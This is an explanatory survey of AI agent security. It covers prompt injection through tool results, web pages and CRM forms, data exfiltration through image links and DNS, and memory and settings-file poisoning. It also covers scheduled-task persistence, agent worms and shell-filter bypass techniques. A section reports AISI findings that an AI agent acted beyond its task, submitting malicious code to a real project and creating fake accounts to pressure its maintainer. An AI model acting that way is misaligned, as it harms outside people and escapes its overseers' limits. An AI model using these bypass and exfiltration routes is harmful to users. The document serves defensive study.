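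To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent whose search tool took the name of a city. The framework inserted that name into a line of Python, which it ran to filter the list of hotels. An attacker who got the model to supply code instead of a city name could therefore run that code. The same mistake allows SQL injection. The framework's developers had added a blocklist of dangerous names, but Python offers many ways to perform the same operation, and the researchers found one that the blocklist didn't cover. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator on the host as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's code.

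The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent had a search tool that used Semantic Kernel's in-memory store with its default settings. MITRE's public record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classifies the flaw as code injection and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw by allowing only a short list of safe operations.

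A developer who applied the Rule of Two to the hotel agent would probably have found only one of the three properties, untrustworthy input, because the hotel list wasn't private and a search changes nothing. But the flaw let code run on the host, where it could read and alter files and contact other computers. This gave the agent the other two properties without any change to its list of tools.

CVE-2026-25592 arose because Semantic Kernel's developers accidentally marked a file-download helper as a tool the model could call in the framework's .NET version. The helper is part of a plugin that lets an agent run Python in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, with functions on the host that copy files in and out. It could save a file anywhere on the host. An injected instruction could have the agent write a program inside the sandbox, where it was harmless, and then download it to a folder whose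 contents Windows runs when the user next signs in.

In this attack, the agent created a file where it was allowed to, then moved it out of the sandbox with a function built to move files, so the attack didn't need to break the sandbox itself. Through a related flaw in the upload helper, an injected instruction could make the agent copy the host's secret keys into the sandbox. In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the download helper from the model's tools and added a check on where the helper may save files when a developer's own code calls it.

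Microsoft argues that in both cases the model worked as designed by turning language into tool calls, and that the fault lay in the framework for trusting the result. It advises developers to treat every argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. This explains the two flaws well, and ordinary code changes fixed them without changing the model. The advice helps less with the stolen contract, where the document is real and the address is valid, so checking the arguments finds nothing wrong.

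### AutoJack: a browsing agent behind the firewall

The Semantic Kernel attacks work only if the model follows a planted instruction, but AutoJack, which Microsoft (2026) described in June, requires only that the agent open a web page.

AutoGen Studio is a tool for building and trying out agents with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. A development version included a local service that started MCP servers, the programs that supply an agent with tools. The service accepted connections only from localhost, the address through which programs on one computer reach each other. Many developers restrict their tools this way because they assume that anything already on the machine belongs to its owner.

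The restriction blocks requests from a malicious site that a developer opens in an ordinary browser, because the browser reports which site each request came from and the service refuses it. According to Microsoft, a page opened by the agent's own browser got through because that browser ran on the same machine and counted as local. The attack also relied on two other weaknesses. The service skipped the login check for this type of connection, even if the developer had turned on authentication elsewhere, and it started whatever program the request named.

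If a user asked an agent to summarise a malicious page, an attacker's program could be running under the user's account within seconds. The attack used a script on the page and didn't depend on the model reading or following any text, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have protected a user who asked for that page. Microsoft notes that its injection detector may catch text that steers an agent towards a malicious site, but can't stop the script that runs once the agent opens it.

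The flaw affected only the few developers who built AutoGen Studio from its development code before the fix, because the vulnerable service never appeared in a published package. AutoJack exploited the agent's location on the same machine as that service, which gave the attacker a form of access that no list of permissions shows. The same pattern could recur wherever an agent that browses the open web shares a machine with services that accept local connections as trusted. Microsoft recommends running the agent's browser under a separate user account, in a container or on a virtual machine, which applies the principle of least privilege.

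### SalesBleed: customer data in the name of a server

SalesBleed was an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to run agents on their customer records. The security company Zenity Labs published it on 24 September. According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), the attack began with a Web-to-Lead form, a standard feature that lets visitors to a company's website enter their details as potential customers, or "leads". The attacker submitted a lead that contained instructions. Salesforce stored it as an ordinary record, and nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to process it.

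The agent then followed the instructions using its own legitimate access. The employee's request concerned one lead, but the agent's query tool could also reach customer accounts and, in a typical installation, contacts and other records. Zenity's demonstration collected company names and deal sizes.

To get the data out, the attacker had to get past Trusted URLs, a Salesforce feature that removes links and images from unapproved domains. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, attributes its failure to addresses that it didn't parse correctly. The agent could put customer data into an image's address, and the employee's browser would request the image automatically. In some cases, the data had already left when the agent told the employee that security policy had blocked the content.

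According to Poireault, the stolen data leaves through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates server names into numerical addresses. Before a browser can load an image, it must look up the server named in the link. That query eventually reaches a name server that the domain's owner controls. If the server's name contains stolen data, the owner can read it from the query, even if the browser never loads the image.

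Antipov instead describes the image request itself and a second route through Slack, a workplace chat service that automatically fetches pages to preview links. The two accounts are compatible because loading an image or preview from a new domain normally starts with a DNS lookup. The difference matters to defenders because a firewall that blocks the web request may still let the lookup through.

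The attack could also damage a company without taking any data. Agentforce's tool for replying in Slack discussions could post without asking the employee or showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use it to send the employee's colleagues phishing messages from a trusted internal sender, even if the company had blocked every way to send data out.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. Poireault writes that Salesforce resolved them on 18 August by fixing the link filter, but the Slack problem took longer. 三村 (2026) writes in the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that Zenity confirmed on 20 August that posts now showed who was behind them, and on 21 September that the agent had to ask before posting. The report mentions no CVE identifier and no known use by real attackers.

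Researchers had attacked Agentforce through the same form a year earlier. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called that attack a "classic lethal trifecta" bug, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes Ravia of Aim Labs, who called it a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of approved addresses. This blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent still read strangers' text and had access to private records, and SalesBleed got past the list. Copilot has a similar history. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three new ways to steal data from it by email without the user clicking anything. Removing the third element of the trifecta is sound in principle, but it fails if the defender misses even one way for data to get out.

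### Damage without a planted instruction

An agent with broad authority can also do harm while pursuing the task its user gave it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations.

AISI asked the agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse, Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

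In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

No outsider was using this agent's authority, so it was not a confused deputy. It needed no special permissions for these steps, since anyone with internet access can open an account and propose a change to a public project. A prompt injection detector would not have caught this, because there was no injection. The trifecta and the Rule of Two offer little help either, because both concern attacks that arrive in what an agent reads.

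The model may have acted this way because it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic describes four separate incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's evaluations that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, so that error can't explain what they did. Mythos 5 may still have taken its targets for part of the exercise, but AISI's counts don't show whether it did.

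The counts also don't show a rate for ordinary use. They come from a single challenge that required hacking skills, and AISI cautioned, according to iTnews, that the conditions differ from those in which customers use Mythos 5. Anthropic offers that model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into its general-release counterpart, Claude Fable 5.

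AISI had given the agents a bounded task but left them free to contact almost anyone while doing it. It has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. It plans to monitor future tests as they run and to control more precisely which parts of the network an agent can reach.

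## How memory, settings and scheduled runs make a compromise last

When a session ends, the runtime discards the context window, including any instructions an attacker planted there. But an agent can save text somewhere it will read again, such as a memory store or a settings file. If it saves the attacker's text, the attack can continue in later sessions without further input from the attacker.

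Suppose a stranger's email persuades the email agent to forward an invoice. The user loses one invoice. If the email instead persuades the agent to note that the user wants all invoices copied to an outside address, the agent may forward every later invoice too. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use a similar example and describe memory with two operations, one that writes and one that reads. Let $M_s$ be what the agent has stored after session $s$, $\tau_s$ the transcript of that session, $x_{s+1}$ the user's next request and $I$ the developer's instructions. Then

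$$M_s = U(M_{s-1}, \tau_s), \qquad c_0^{(s+1)} = I \oplus \rho(M_s, x_{s+1}) \oplus x_{s+1}.$$

The operation $U$ updates the store, and $\rho$ selects the part of it that goes into the next session's opening context. The attacker needs to influence only one transcript. In any later session,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{read back} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{read back}).$$

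A defence can target any of these factors, but the agent may read and follow a saved instruction in every session until someone removes it.

### Long-term memory

Agents keep notes on their users' preferences, facts they have come across and how earlier tasks went. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text gets into these notes. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, or follow standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. When the context window fills up, it may store a summary of the conversation. Some agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure.

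Only the explicit request needs to be worded like a command. A document might state, as a routine fact about the office network, that staff confirm their passwords on a certain outside website, and the agent may save this as company policy. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information.

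A compromise is more likely to last when an agent saves and reloads its notes freely. Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, which saves more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searched its memory only when the model called a search tool. Attack texts got into memory in 67% of tests on Hermes and 34% on OpenClaw. Once in memory, they changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session 65% of the time on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an older open-weight model, so I trust the gap between them more than the absolute rates.

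Commercial assistants also store false memories. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had worked in their test environment and tried them by hand on live web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that the problem exists in deployed products but don't measure how common it is.

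The runtime could stop the attack when the agent saves a note, by recording where each note came from and refusing to save claims about the user that arrive in a stranger's document. Dash and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking, along with narrower rules on what an agent may save. The runtime could also withhold notes from untrusted sources when the agent is about to do something risky.

### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

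Yang and colleagues tested how long an attack keeps working after a single exposure. They arranged simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into 155 sequences, treating each task as a separate session. In the main tests, they added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and injected nothing after that. Each later session began with a fresh context window plus whatever the memory system retrieved. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and they tested it with each of five open-source memory systems.

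The researchers also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refine the attack text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. The table gives the share of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once after the first session.

| Memory system | Original text, tasks of one kind | Refined text, tasks of one kind | Mixed tasks, after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
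| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

Storage alone doesn't explain these differences. With the original text, four systems saved some version of the instruction in at least 97% of runs. Mem0 saved it in 61%, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and drops the rest. Graphiti often failed to retrieve the instruction. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, it had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only facts about relationships between people and things, which didn't include the instruction.

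For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations per sequence. Every system retrieved the attacker's text less often than in mixed tasks without this history, because the text had to compete with more stored memories. For Letta, retrieval fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the agent never acted on the text. An established user may therefore be safer than someone whose agent reads a malicious document on its first day. But a low rate can add up over many tasks. With Memora, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 5.3% of later tasks, yet did so at least once in 45.2% of sequences.

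Deleting the original note may not remove a planted instruction. When an agent acts on the instruction, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction too. With the refined text, 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved the attacker's instruction retrieved at least one copy that the agent had made or altered after the original session. Several matching notes can also make the instruction look like one of the user's habits.

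### Files that hold instructions and settings

Many agents read their instructions and settings from ordinary files, often in the same folder as the user's work. If an attacker gets the agent to edit one of these files, the software later loads the attacker's text automatically, without needing a search system to find it. If the file controls permissions, the edit can also remove the checks that would have stopped the attacker's next step.

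This happened in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by one of the flaw's finders, describes how Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor could create and change files in a project and save them to disk without asking the user to review them. These included the project's settings file, where one setting turned off the approval Copilot needed before running commands.

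An attacker could plant an instruction in source code, a web page or a bug report. When Copilot read the instruction, it edited the settings file. The new setting took effect at once, and Copilot ran the attacker's command on the developer's computer. In the researcher's demonstration, the command opened the calculator.

Let $G_e(a) = 1$ if the runtime carries out call $a$ without asking anyone when the environment is in state $e$. With $w$ for the edit to the settings file and $r$ for the command, the flaw was

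$$G_{e_0}(w) = 1, \qquad G_{e_0}(r) = 0, \qquad e_1 = T(e_0, w), \qquad G_{e_1}(r) = 1.$$

The approval check protected the command but not the check's own setting. In a sound design, an action that skips approval cannot let another action skip approval that it would otherwise have needed. Formally, $G_{T(e,a)}(b) \le G_e(b)$ for every call $b$ whenever $G_e(a) = 1$.

The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft replied some weeks later that it already knew of the problem. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 12 August. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives the first fixed version of Visual Studio 2022 but doesn't explain what Microsoft changed or list VS Code, the separate editor in which the researcher demonstrated the attack. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 13 August.

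Locking that one setting would not have been enough, because Embrace The Red found other project files that Copilot could edit and that could lead to code running, including task definitions and lists of MCP servers. When developers use several agents in one project, one agent can also rewrite the list of commands that another is allowed to run. The post recommends that a person approve file changes before the agent makes them. A narrower remedy is to keep settings that control permissions outside any folder the agent can write to.

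Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows how hard it can be to undo such an edit. A document led OpenClaw to add a chat channel that the attacker controlled. Through that channel, the attacker had the agent create a Windows task that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes. SOUL.md defines the agent's character and limits, and OpenClaw loads it into every interaction. The new text told the agent to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server.

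A user who noticed and removed the strange channel would still have a compromised agent. If they also restored SOUL.md, the scheduled task would overwrite it again within two minutes. The task was scheduled in Windows, so it would not appear in OpenClaw's own list of scheduled jobs. File permissions can prevent the overwriting only if the agent runs under an account that can't change its own instruction files. An agent with a command line and full access to the user's account can usually change anything the user can.

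### Scheduled runs

A scheduled run starts the loop without a request from the user, so the agent can read new text from outsiders, or old text from its own files, while nobody is watching. According to OpenClaw's earlier documentation, a feature called the heartbeat woke the agent every 30 minutes by default and had it read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent could edit this checklist, and the user saw no message if nothing needed attention.

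HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes a web page that got the agent to write an attacker's instructions into a file. The agent then waited silently for commands from the attacker's server. MITRE (2026) analysed the attack and reports that it put malicious instructions into future system prompts.

The heartbeat also exposed the agent to false information that contained no instructions. By default, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read in the background stayed in the context for the user's next question. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted false claims there, such as a recommendation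 for a software version with a known security flaw.

After the agent read a post in the background, the researchers gave it unrelated tasks, asked it to save its notes and started a new session. The wording of the save request mattered a lot.

| User's request before the session ended | False claim saved | Agent misled in the next session | Agent misled, with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
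| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| A direct request to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% |
| A request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91% | 76% | 42% |

In these tests, a sensible request from the user led the agent to save the false claim to long-term memory. The user had never seen the post, so had no reason to exclude it. Web search helped, but the agent did not always use it or accept what it found.

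OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that scheduled checks are now ordinary jobs and no longer read HEARTBEAT.md, which closes the route through that file. The default check still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, though users can give a job a fresh context instead. Each job can also have a private notepad, which the agent may update during one run and which is included in the context of the next. An attacker who influences one run could therefore still leave text for later runs of the same job, but that run can't edit other jobs' notepads.

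An agent that can create scheduled jobs gives an attacker another way to make a compromise last. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces an attack through OpenClaw's scheduled jobs (formerly "cron jobs"). Text from an outsider leads the agent to schedule an action, and the job later runs with the owner's authority when the attacker is no longer involved. The scheduler is a confused deputy here because it stores what to run and when, but not who originated the request. The job survives a restart because OpenClaw keeps its jobs in a database.

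Maloyan and Namiot propose tracking where a requested action came from and asking the owner to approve the action if the source is untrusted. Each approval would cover one exact action, identified by a digital fingerprint, and would work only once, so an attacker could not reuse it for a reworded or repeated command. They give a proof that the check is sound under seven stated conditions and have built part of it, but have left the experiments for later work.

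### Messages to other agents

An agent can also write text that someone else's agent will read, in an email, a shared document or a code repository. If the text makes the receiving agent send it on, the attack can spread without further work from the attacker. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory with Morris II, a prompt that email assistants copied into their own messages. They named it after the 1988 internet worm.

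Whether such a prompt spreads widely depends on two numbers. If each compromised agent sends it to $k$ new agents, and each of those obeys and forwards it with probability $p$, the average number of new victims per victim is

$$R = kp.$$

When $R$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out after compromising an expected $1/(1-R)$ agents, including the first. With 50 contacts and a 1% success rate, $R$ is 0.5 and the expected total is two. At 3%, $R$ is 1.5 and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new contacts. A modest improvement in the model's resistance, or a limit on how many people an agent may message unprompted, can therefore be enough to keep an attack small. The formula assumes that agents are equally vulnerable and that their contacts don't overlap, but real address books do overlap.

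*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between agents and persists by editing their settings. In its experiments, a single message led an OpenClaw agent to change its core configuration. The agent then ran the attacker's payload at each restart and passed the attack to every new agent it met. The attack ran on a controlled testbed with five language models, and a further experiment found the same weaknesses in Hermes Agent.

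Attacks between agents have also occurred outside laboratories, on the live Moltbook network, according to Zenity Labs. But an attack by one agent on another falls far short of a worm that each victim passes on. I know of no documented case of such a worm spreading among real users' agents, though the evidence is too thin to rule one out. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies with public materials and found that most tested single agents.

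To stop the spread, a receiving agent has to treat a message from another agent as untrusted even if it comes from a colleague's account, because an honest colleague's agent may be compromised. Requiring a person to approve outgoing messages would also slow an outbreak, but it would remove much of the convenience that leads people to connect agents.

### Endless loops and exhausted quotas

An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to keep an agent busy, for example in one of the unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues found. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites research on "stealthy token exhaustion", which uses up the tokens that an agent's owner pays for.

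Costs can rise faster than the number of steps, because the model receives the whole context again each time. If the context starts with $c$ tokens and each step adds $d$, the model processes

$$nc + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens over $n$ calls. With $c = 10{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, 100 calls use about 6 million tokens and 400 calls use about 84 million. Four times as many calls therefore cost about 14 times as many tokens. Reusing earlier computation makes repeated text cheaper, and summarising a long conversation limits its length, but neither stops the loop.

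Scheduled runs can use a lot of tokens even when nothing goes wrong. OpenClaw's earlier documentation put a heartbeat with the full conversation history at around 100,000 tokens, which comes to 4.8 million a day at one run every 30 minutes. Using a fresh session cut each run to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day. It also kept the user's conversation separate from whatever the agent read in the background.

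Time limits help only if they are short enough. OpenClaw's scheduler stops an isolated run after 60 minutes unless the user sets another limit, while the general default for an agent's turn is 48 hours. Time limits also don't limit the number of runs. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists incoming Gmail messages among the events that can start the agent, so if the user has set up that trigger, an outsider can start runs by sending email.

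A spending cap prevents a ruinous bill, but it also lets an attacker stop the agent by sending junk messages until the day's budget is used up. The agent then can't process real messages, and other agents that share its account with the model provider may stop too. Separate budgets for each job and each source of messages would limit the damage. For example, an agent that watches for security alerts should not share a quota with one that answers email from strangers.

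## Flaws in the software around the model, as recorded for OpenClaw

Much of an agent's software does routine work, such as receiving messages, checking who sent them, storing passwords and running commands. This code can have the same kinds of bugs as any other program, and they can expose an agent to attack even if its language model makes no mistakes. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has an unusually long public record of such bugs, with 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

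Attention partly explains the number of flaws recorded for OpenClaw. Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was renamed Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. It gained 60,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) within four days and had more than 360,000 by late April. The project had no security response team in its first weeks as OpenClaw. Many people were therefore examining very new code, so the total is weak evidence that OpenClaw is worse than a less popular agent.

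### From a message to a command

Suppose the owner sends OpenClaw a Telegram message asking it to find large files in the downloads folder. A channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging service, checks the sender against an allowlist. It then passes the message to the gateway, a central server that authenticates connections and routes traffic between the other parts. The agent runtime assembles the context window, including the text of any installed skills, and sends it to the model.

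If the model replies with a tool call, the runtime may carry it out directly, for example by reading a file. The runtime sends shell commands (typed commands interpreted by a program called a shell) back through the gateway to the node host, a program on the owner's computer. The node host checks each command against a second allowlist and any saved approvals. The command then runs either in a Docker container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, or directly on the computer with full access to its files.

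Each part on this path applies its own rules for what to trust. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted all 470 advisories by the part of the software where the flawed operation occurs.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories in the February snapshot | Advisories by 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
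| Command policy (the node host's checks) | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. It connects all the other parts, so an attacker who controls it can reach each of them.

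The researchers' detailed discussion mostly covers the February snapshot. Many of the flaws in it would be familiar to people who maintain web servers. Of the snapshot's 40 tool-dispatch advisories, 30 concerned files and processes. In some, the code checked that a file was inside a permitted folder before following links that led out of that folder. In others, the code checked the size of incoming data only after setting aside memory for it.

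The container flaws arose because OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could give the container access to Docker's controls, and through them to the whole computer. Until the fix, which added 691 lines and removed 6, the isolation depended entirely on Docker's defaults.

### An allowlist that accepted a changeable name

Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. Users can change the display name whenever they like. OpenClaw's adapter for the service checked both against the owner's allowlist. With $L$ for the allowlist, $i$ for the sender's ID and $n$ for the display name, the adapter accepted a message when

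$$i \in L \quad \text{or} \quad n \in L.$$

An owner who wanted to approve the user with the ID "alice" would put "alice" in $L$. Anyone else on the same Nextcloud server could then change their own display name to "alice", and OpenClaw would treat their messages as coming from an approved sender. They needed no special permissions and didn't have to deceive the model. According to OpenClaw's security guide, any approved sender can prompt tool calls within the agent's permissions, which may include running commands.

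The developers knew about the second condition. The code recorded whether each match came from the ID or the name, and a test confirmed that matching by name worked but didn't check whether it was safe.

The fix only removed code. The developers removed the display name from the function that checks the allowlist and from the three places that call it, so the only remaining condition is $i \in L$. They also removed "name" from the list of possible match types, so the compiler now reports an error if any other code still depends on it.

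Telegram had the same flaw with usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim. An owner who had approved a friend's username might later be approving a stranger. Here the developers also had to repair existing settings, so they wrote a tool that looks up each approved username and replaces it with the account's permanent number. The tool can't detect whether a stranger has already claimed the username, and if one had, it would approve the stranger's number.

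Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake in 13 of the advisories in the February snapshot, across services including Discord, Google Chat and iMessage. Each adapter had its own identity check, and they argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13. One repeated misunderstanding therefore added 13 advisories to the table's channel count. In May, OpenClaw's guide still listed matching by name as an option for eight channels, under settings whose names begin with "dangerously".

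### Sending the gateway's password to an attacker

CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker take over OpenClaw if its owner clicked a link. OpenClaw's gateway accepts requests from anyone who presents its token, a secret that works like a password. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026), versions before 2026.1.29 accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking, and sent the token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and receive the token when the owner clicked it. They could then use the token to control the victim's OpenClaw and run code on the victim's computer.

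Li and colleagues give the vulnerability's severity as 8.8 out of 10. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) credits researchers at DepthFirst with discovering what appears to be the same flaw in late January.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar attack that starts with the model instead of a link. They reconstructed it from three fixes the developers made in February. Each advisory was rated moderate or high, but together the flaws let an attacker go from a tool call to running any command on the owner's computer.

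| Flaw | What it gave an attacker | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The code for outgoing messages accepted any gateway address | A connection from OpenClaw to the attacker's server | Ignore addresses supplied this way |
| A tool available to the model also accepted any gateway address, and sent the token there | The gateway's token | Accept only local addresses and the one the owner has configured |
| Anyone with the token could edit the list of approved commands through the gateway | Permission to run any command | Remove the editing functions from that route |

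The last flaw resembles the one in GitHub Copilot, where the agent could edit the setting that controlled its own approvals. OpenClaw's developers had assumed that anyone allowed to run commands should also be allowed to change the rules about which commands may run. The flaw looked modest by itself because that assumption causes little trouble while only the owner has the token.

The researchers call this attack "unauthenticated" because the attacker starts without a password. But the attacker still has to get the model to make a tool call with the wrong address, for example through an email the agent reads. Resistance to prompt injection would therefore help against this attack, but not against CVE-2026-25253, in which the owner clicks the link.

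Fixing these flaws left the same underlying mistake in at least one other feature. A July advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), describes how that feature could send gateway credentials to an address the model supplied. This time the address had to be on the same computer, so an attacker would also need a program listening there.

### Filters that judge a command by its text

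The command policy is meant to let owners approve some commands in advance and block or question the rest. Its filter has to decide from the text of a command what the command will do. Let $s$ be that text, $w$ the state of the computer, including its programs and files, and $E(s, w)$ the effects of running the command. With $H$ for the set of harmful effects, the filter is safe only if, for every command and every state of the computer,

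$$F(s) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; E(s, w) \cap H = \varnothing.$$

The filter reads the text $s$, but the effects of running it also depend on how the shell rewrites it, which programs are installed and what is in the files those programs read. Many different texts can have the same effect, so blocking one leaves the others. The same text can also be harmless on one computer and destructive on another.

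OpenClaw's developers fixed three bypasses of the filter between 22 and 24 February. In one, the filter and the shell used different rules for where a line ended, so the filter missed a second command. In another, an owner who approved a program for one job also approved it for others, because the program bundled many tools under one name. In the third, the filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name but allowed the shortened form, which many programs also accept.

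OSV (2026), an open database of vulnerabilities, lists the shortened-option flaw under CWE-184 (incomplete list of disallowed inputs) and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization). The developers made the filter recognise shortened names. However, OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026) records another bypass of the same filter, which uses a different way of writing options and could let an attacker write to any file.

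Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell. This would stop the bypass that depends on how the shell reads a line, but not the other two, because bundled tools and shortened options are features of the programs themselves.

Many owners don't use the filter. According to OpenClaw's guide in May, the default for an owner who was the only user was to run commands on the computer without asking for approval. The guide described this as a deliberate choice, "not a vulnerability by itself", and recommended sandboxing for stronger protection, although the sandbox was also off by default. The 77 command-policy advisories therefore mattered most to cautious owners who had turned on the filter and relied on it.

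### GuardFall: the same problem in other agents

Adversa AI, a security company, found a similar bypass in Hermes Agent and then examined ten other popular open-source agents. The company's *GuardFall* reports that ten of the eleven left a way for injected text to run harmful commands. OpenClaw was not in the survey.

The company tested five ways to get a harmful command past the filter. Three rely on the shell to remove quotation marks, insert spaces or compute part of the command after the filter has approved it. A fourth encodes the harmful text and decodes it just before it runs. The fifth uses everyday programs, undisguised, with options that make them delete or overwrite files.

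In Adversa AI's own breakdown of GuardFall, the problem varies among the ten affected agents, and five of them did not depend on a command filter. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes GuardFall more simply, as one flaw that lets attackers bypass such filters.

| Main protection | Agents | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A search for dangerous patterns in the raw text | 3 | The shell changed the text after the check |
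| A similar search after splitting the command into words | 2 | It missed some nested commands, and harmful options of approved programs |
| Approval by a person, with no filter | 3 | An automatic mode removed the person |
| A container | 2 | A documented "local" mode ran commands outside it |
| Staged analysis that asks a person when unsure | 1 (Continue) | It held in the default mode |

Among the simplest filters, the one in opencode missed all 16 disguised commands and the one in Goose missed 22 of 23. Cline's optional filter, which splits commands into words, missed 8 of 13 when it only blocked listed commands, but 2 of 13 when it also required commands to be on an approved list. This fits the formula, because an approved list leaves an attacker fewer texts to choose from.

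A filter that handled all five disguises could still fail if the harm was in $w$ rather than in the command. In one laboratory test, the company gave an agent a software project containing a build file, which lists the steps for routine jobs such as running tests. An attacker had added a step that deleted the owner's cloud credentials. The agent read the project and ran its tests as it normally would, with a command that named only the tests, and this deleted the credentials.

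These results depend on two conditions. First, the model has to write the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the live tests, refused direct requests but complied when the command looked like routine work, and newer models may behave differently. Second, the agent has to run either without a person approving each command or outside its container. Both are common in automated code testing, where "auto-yes" modes are the default, according to researcher Ben Simon, quoted in SecurityWeek. A malicious project can sometimes enable such a mode itself through a settings file that the agent loads.

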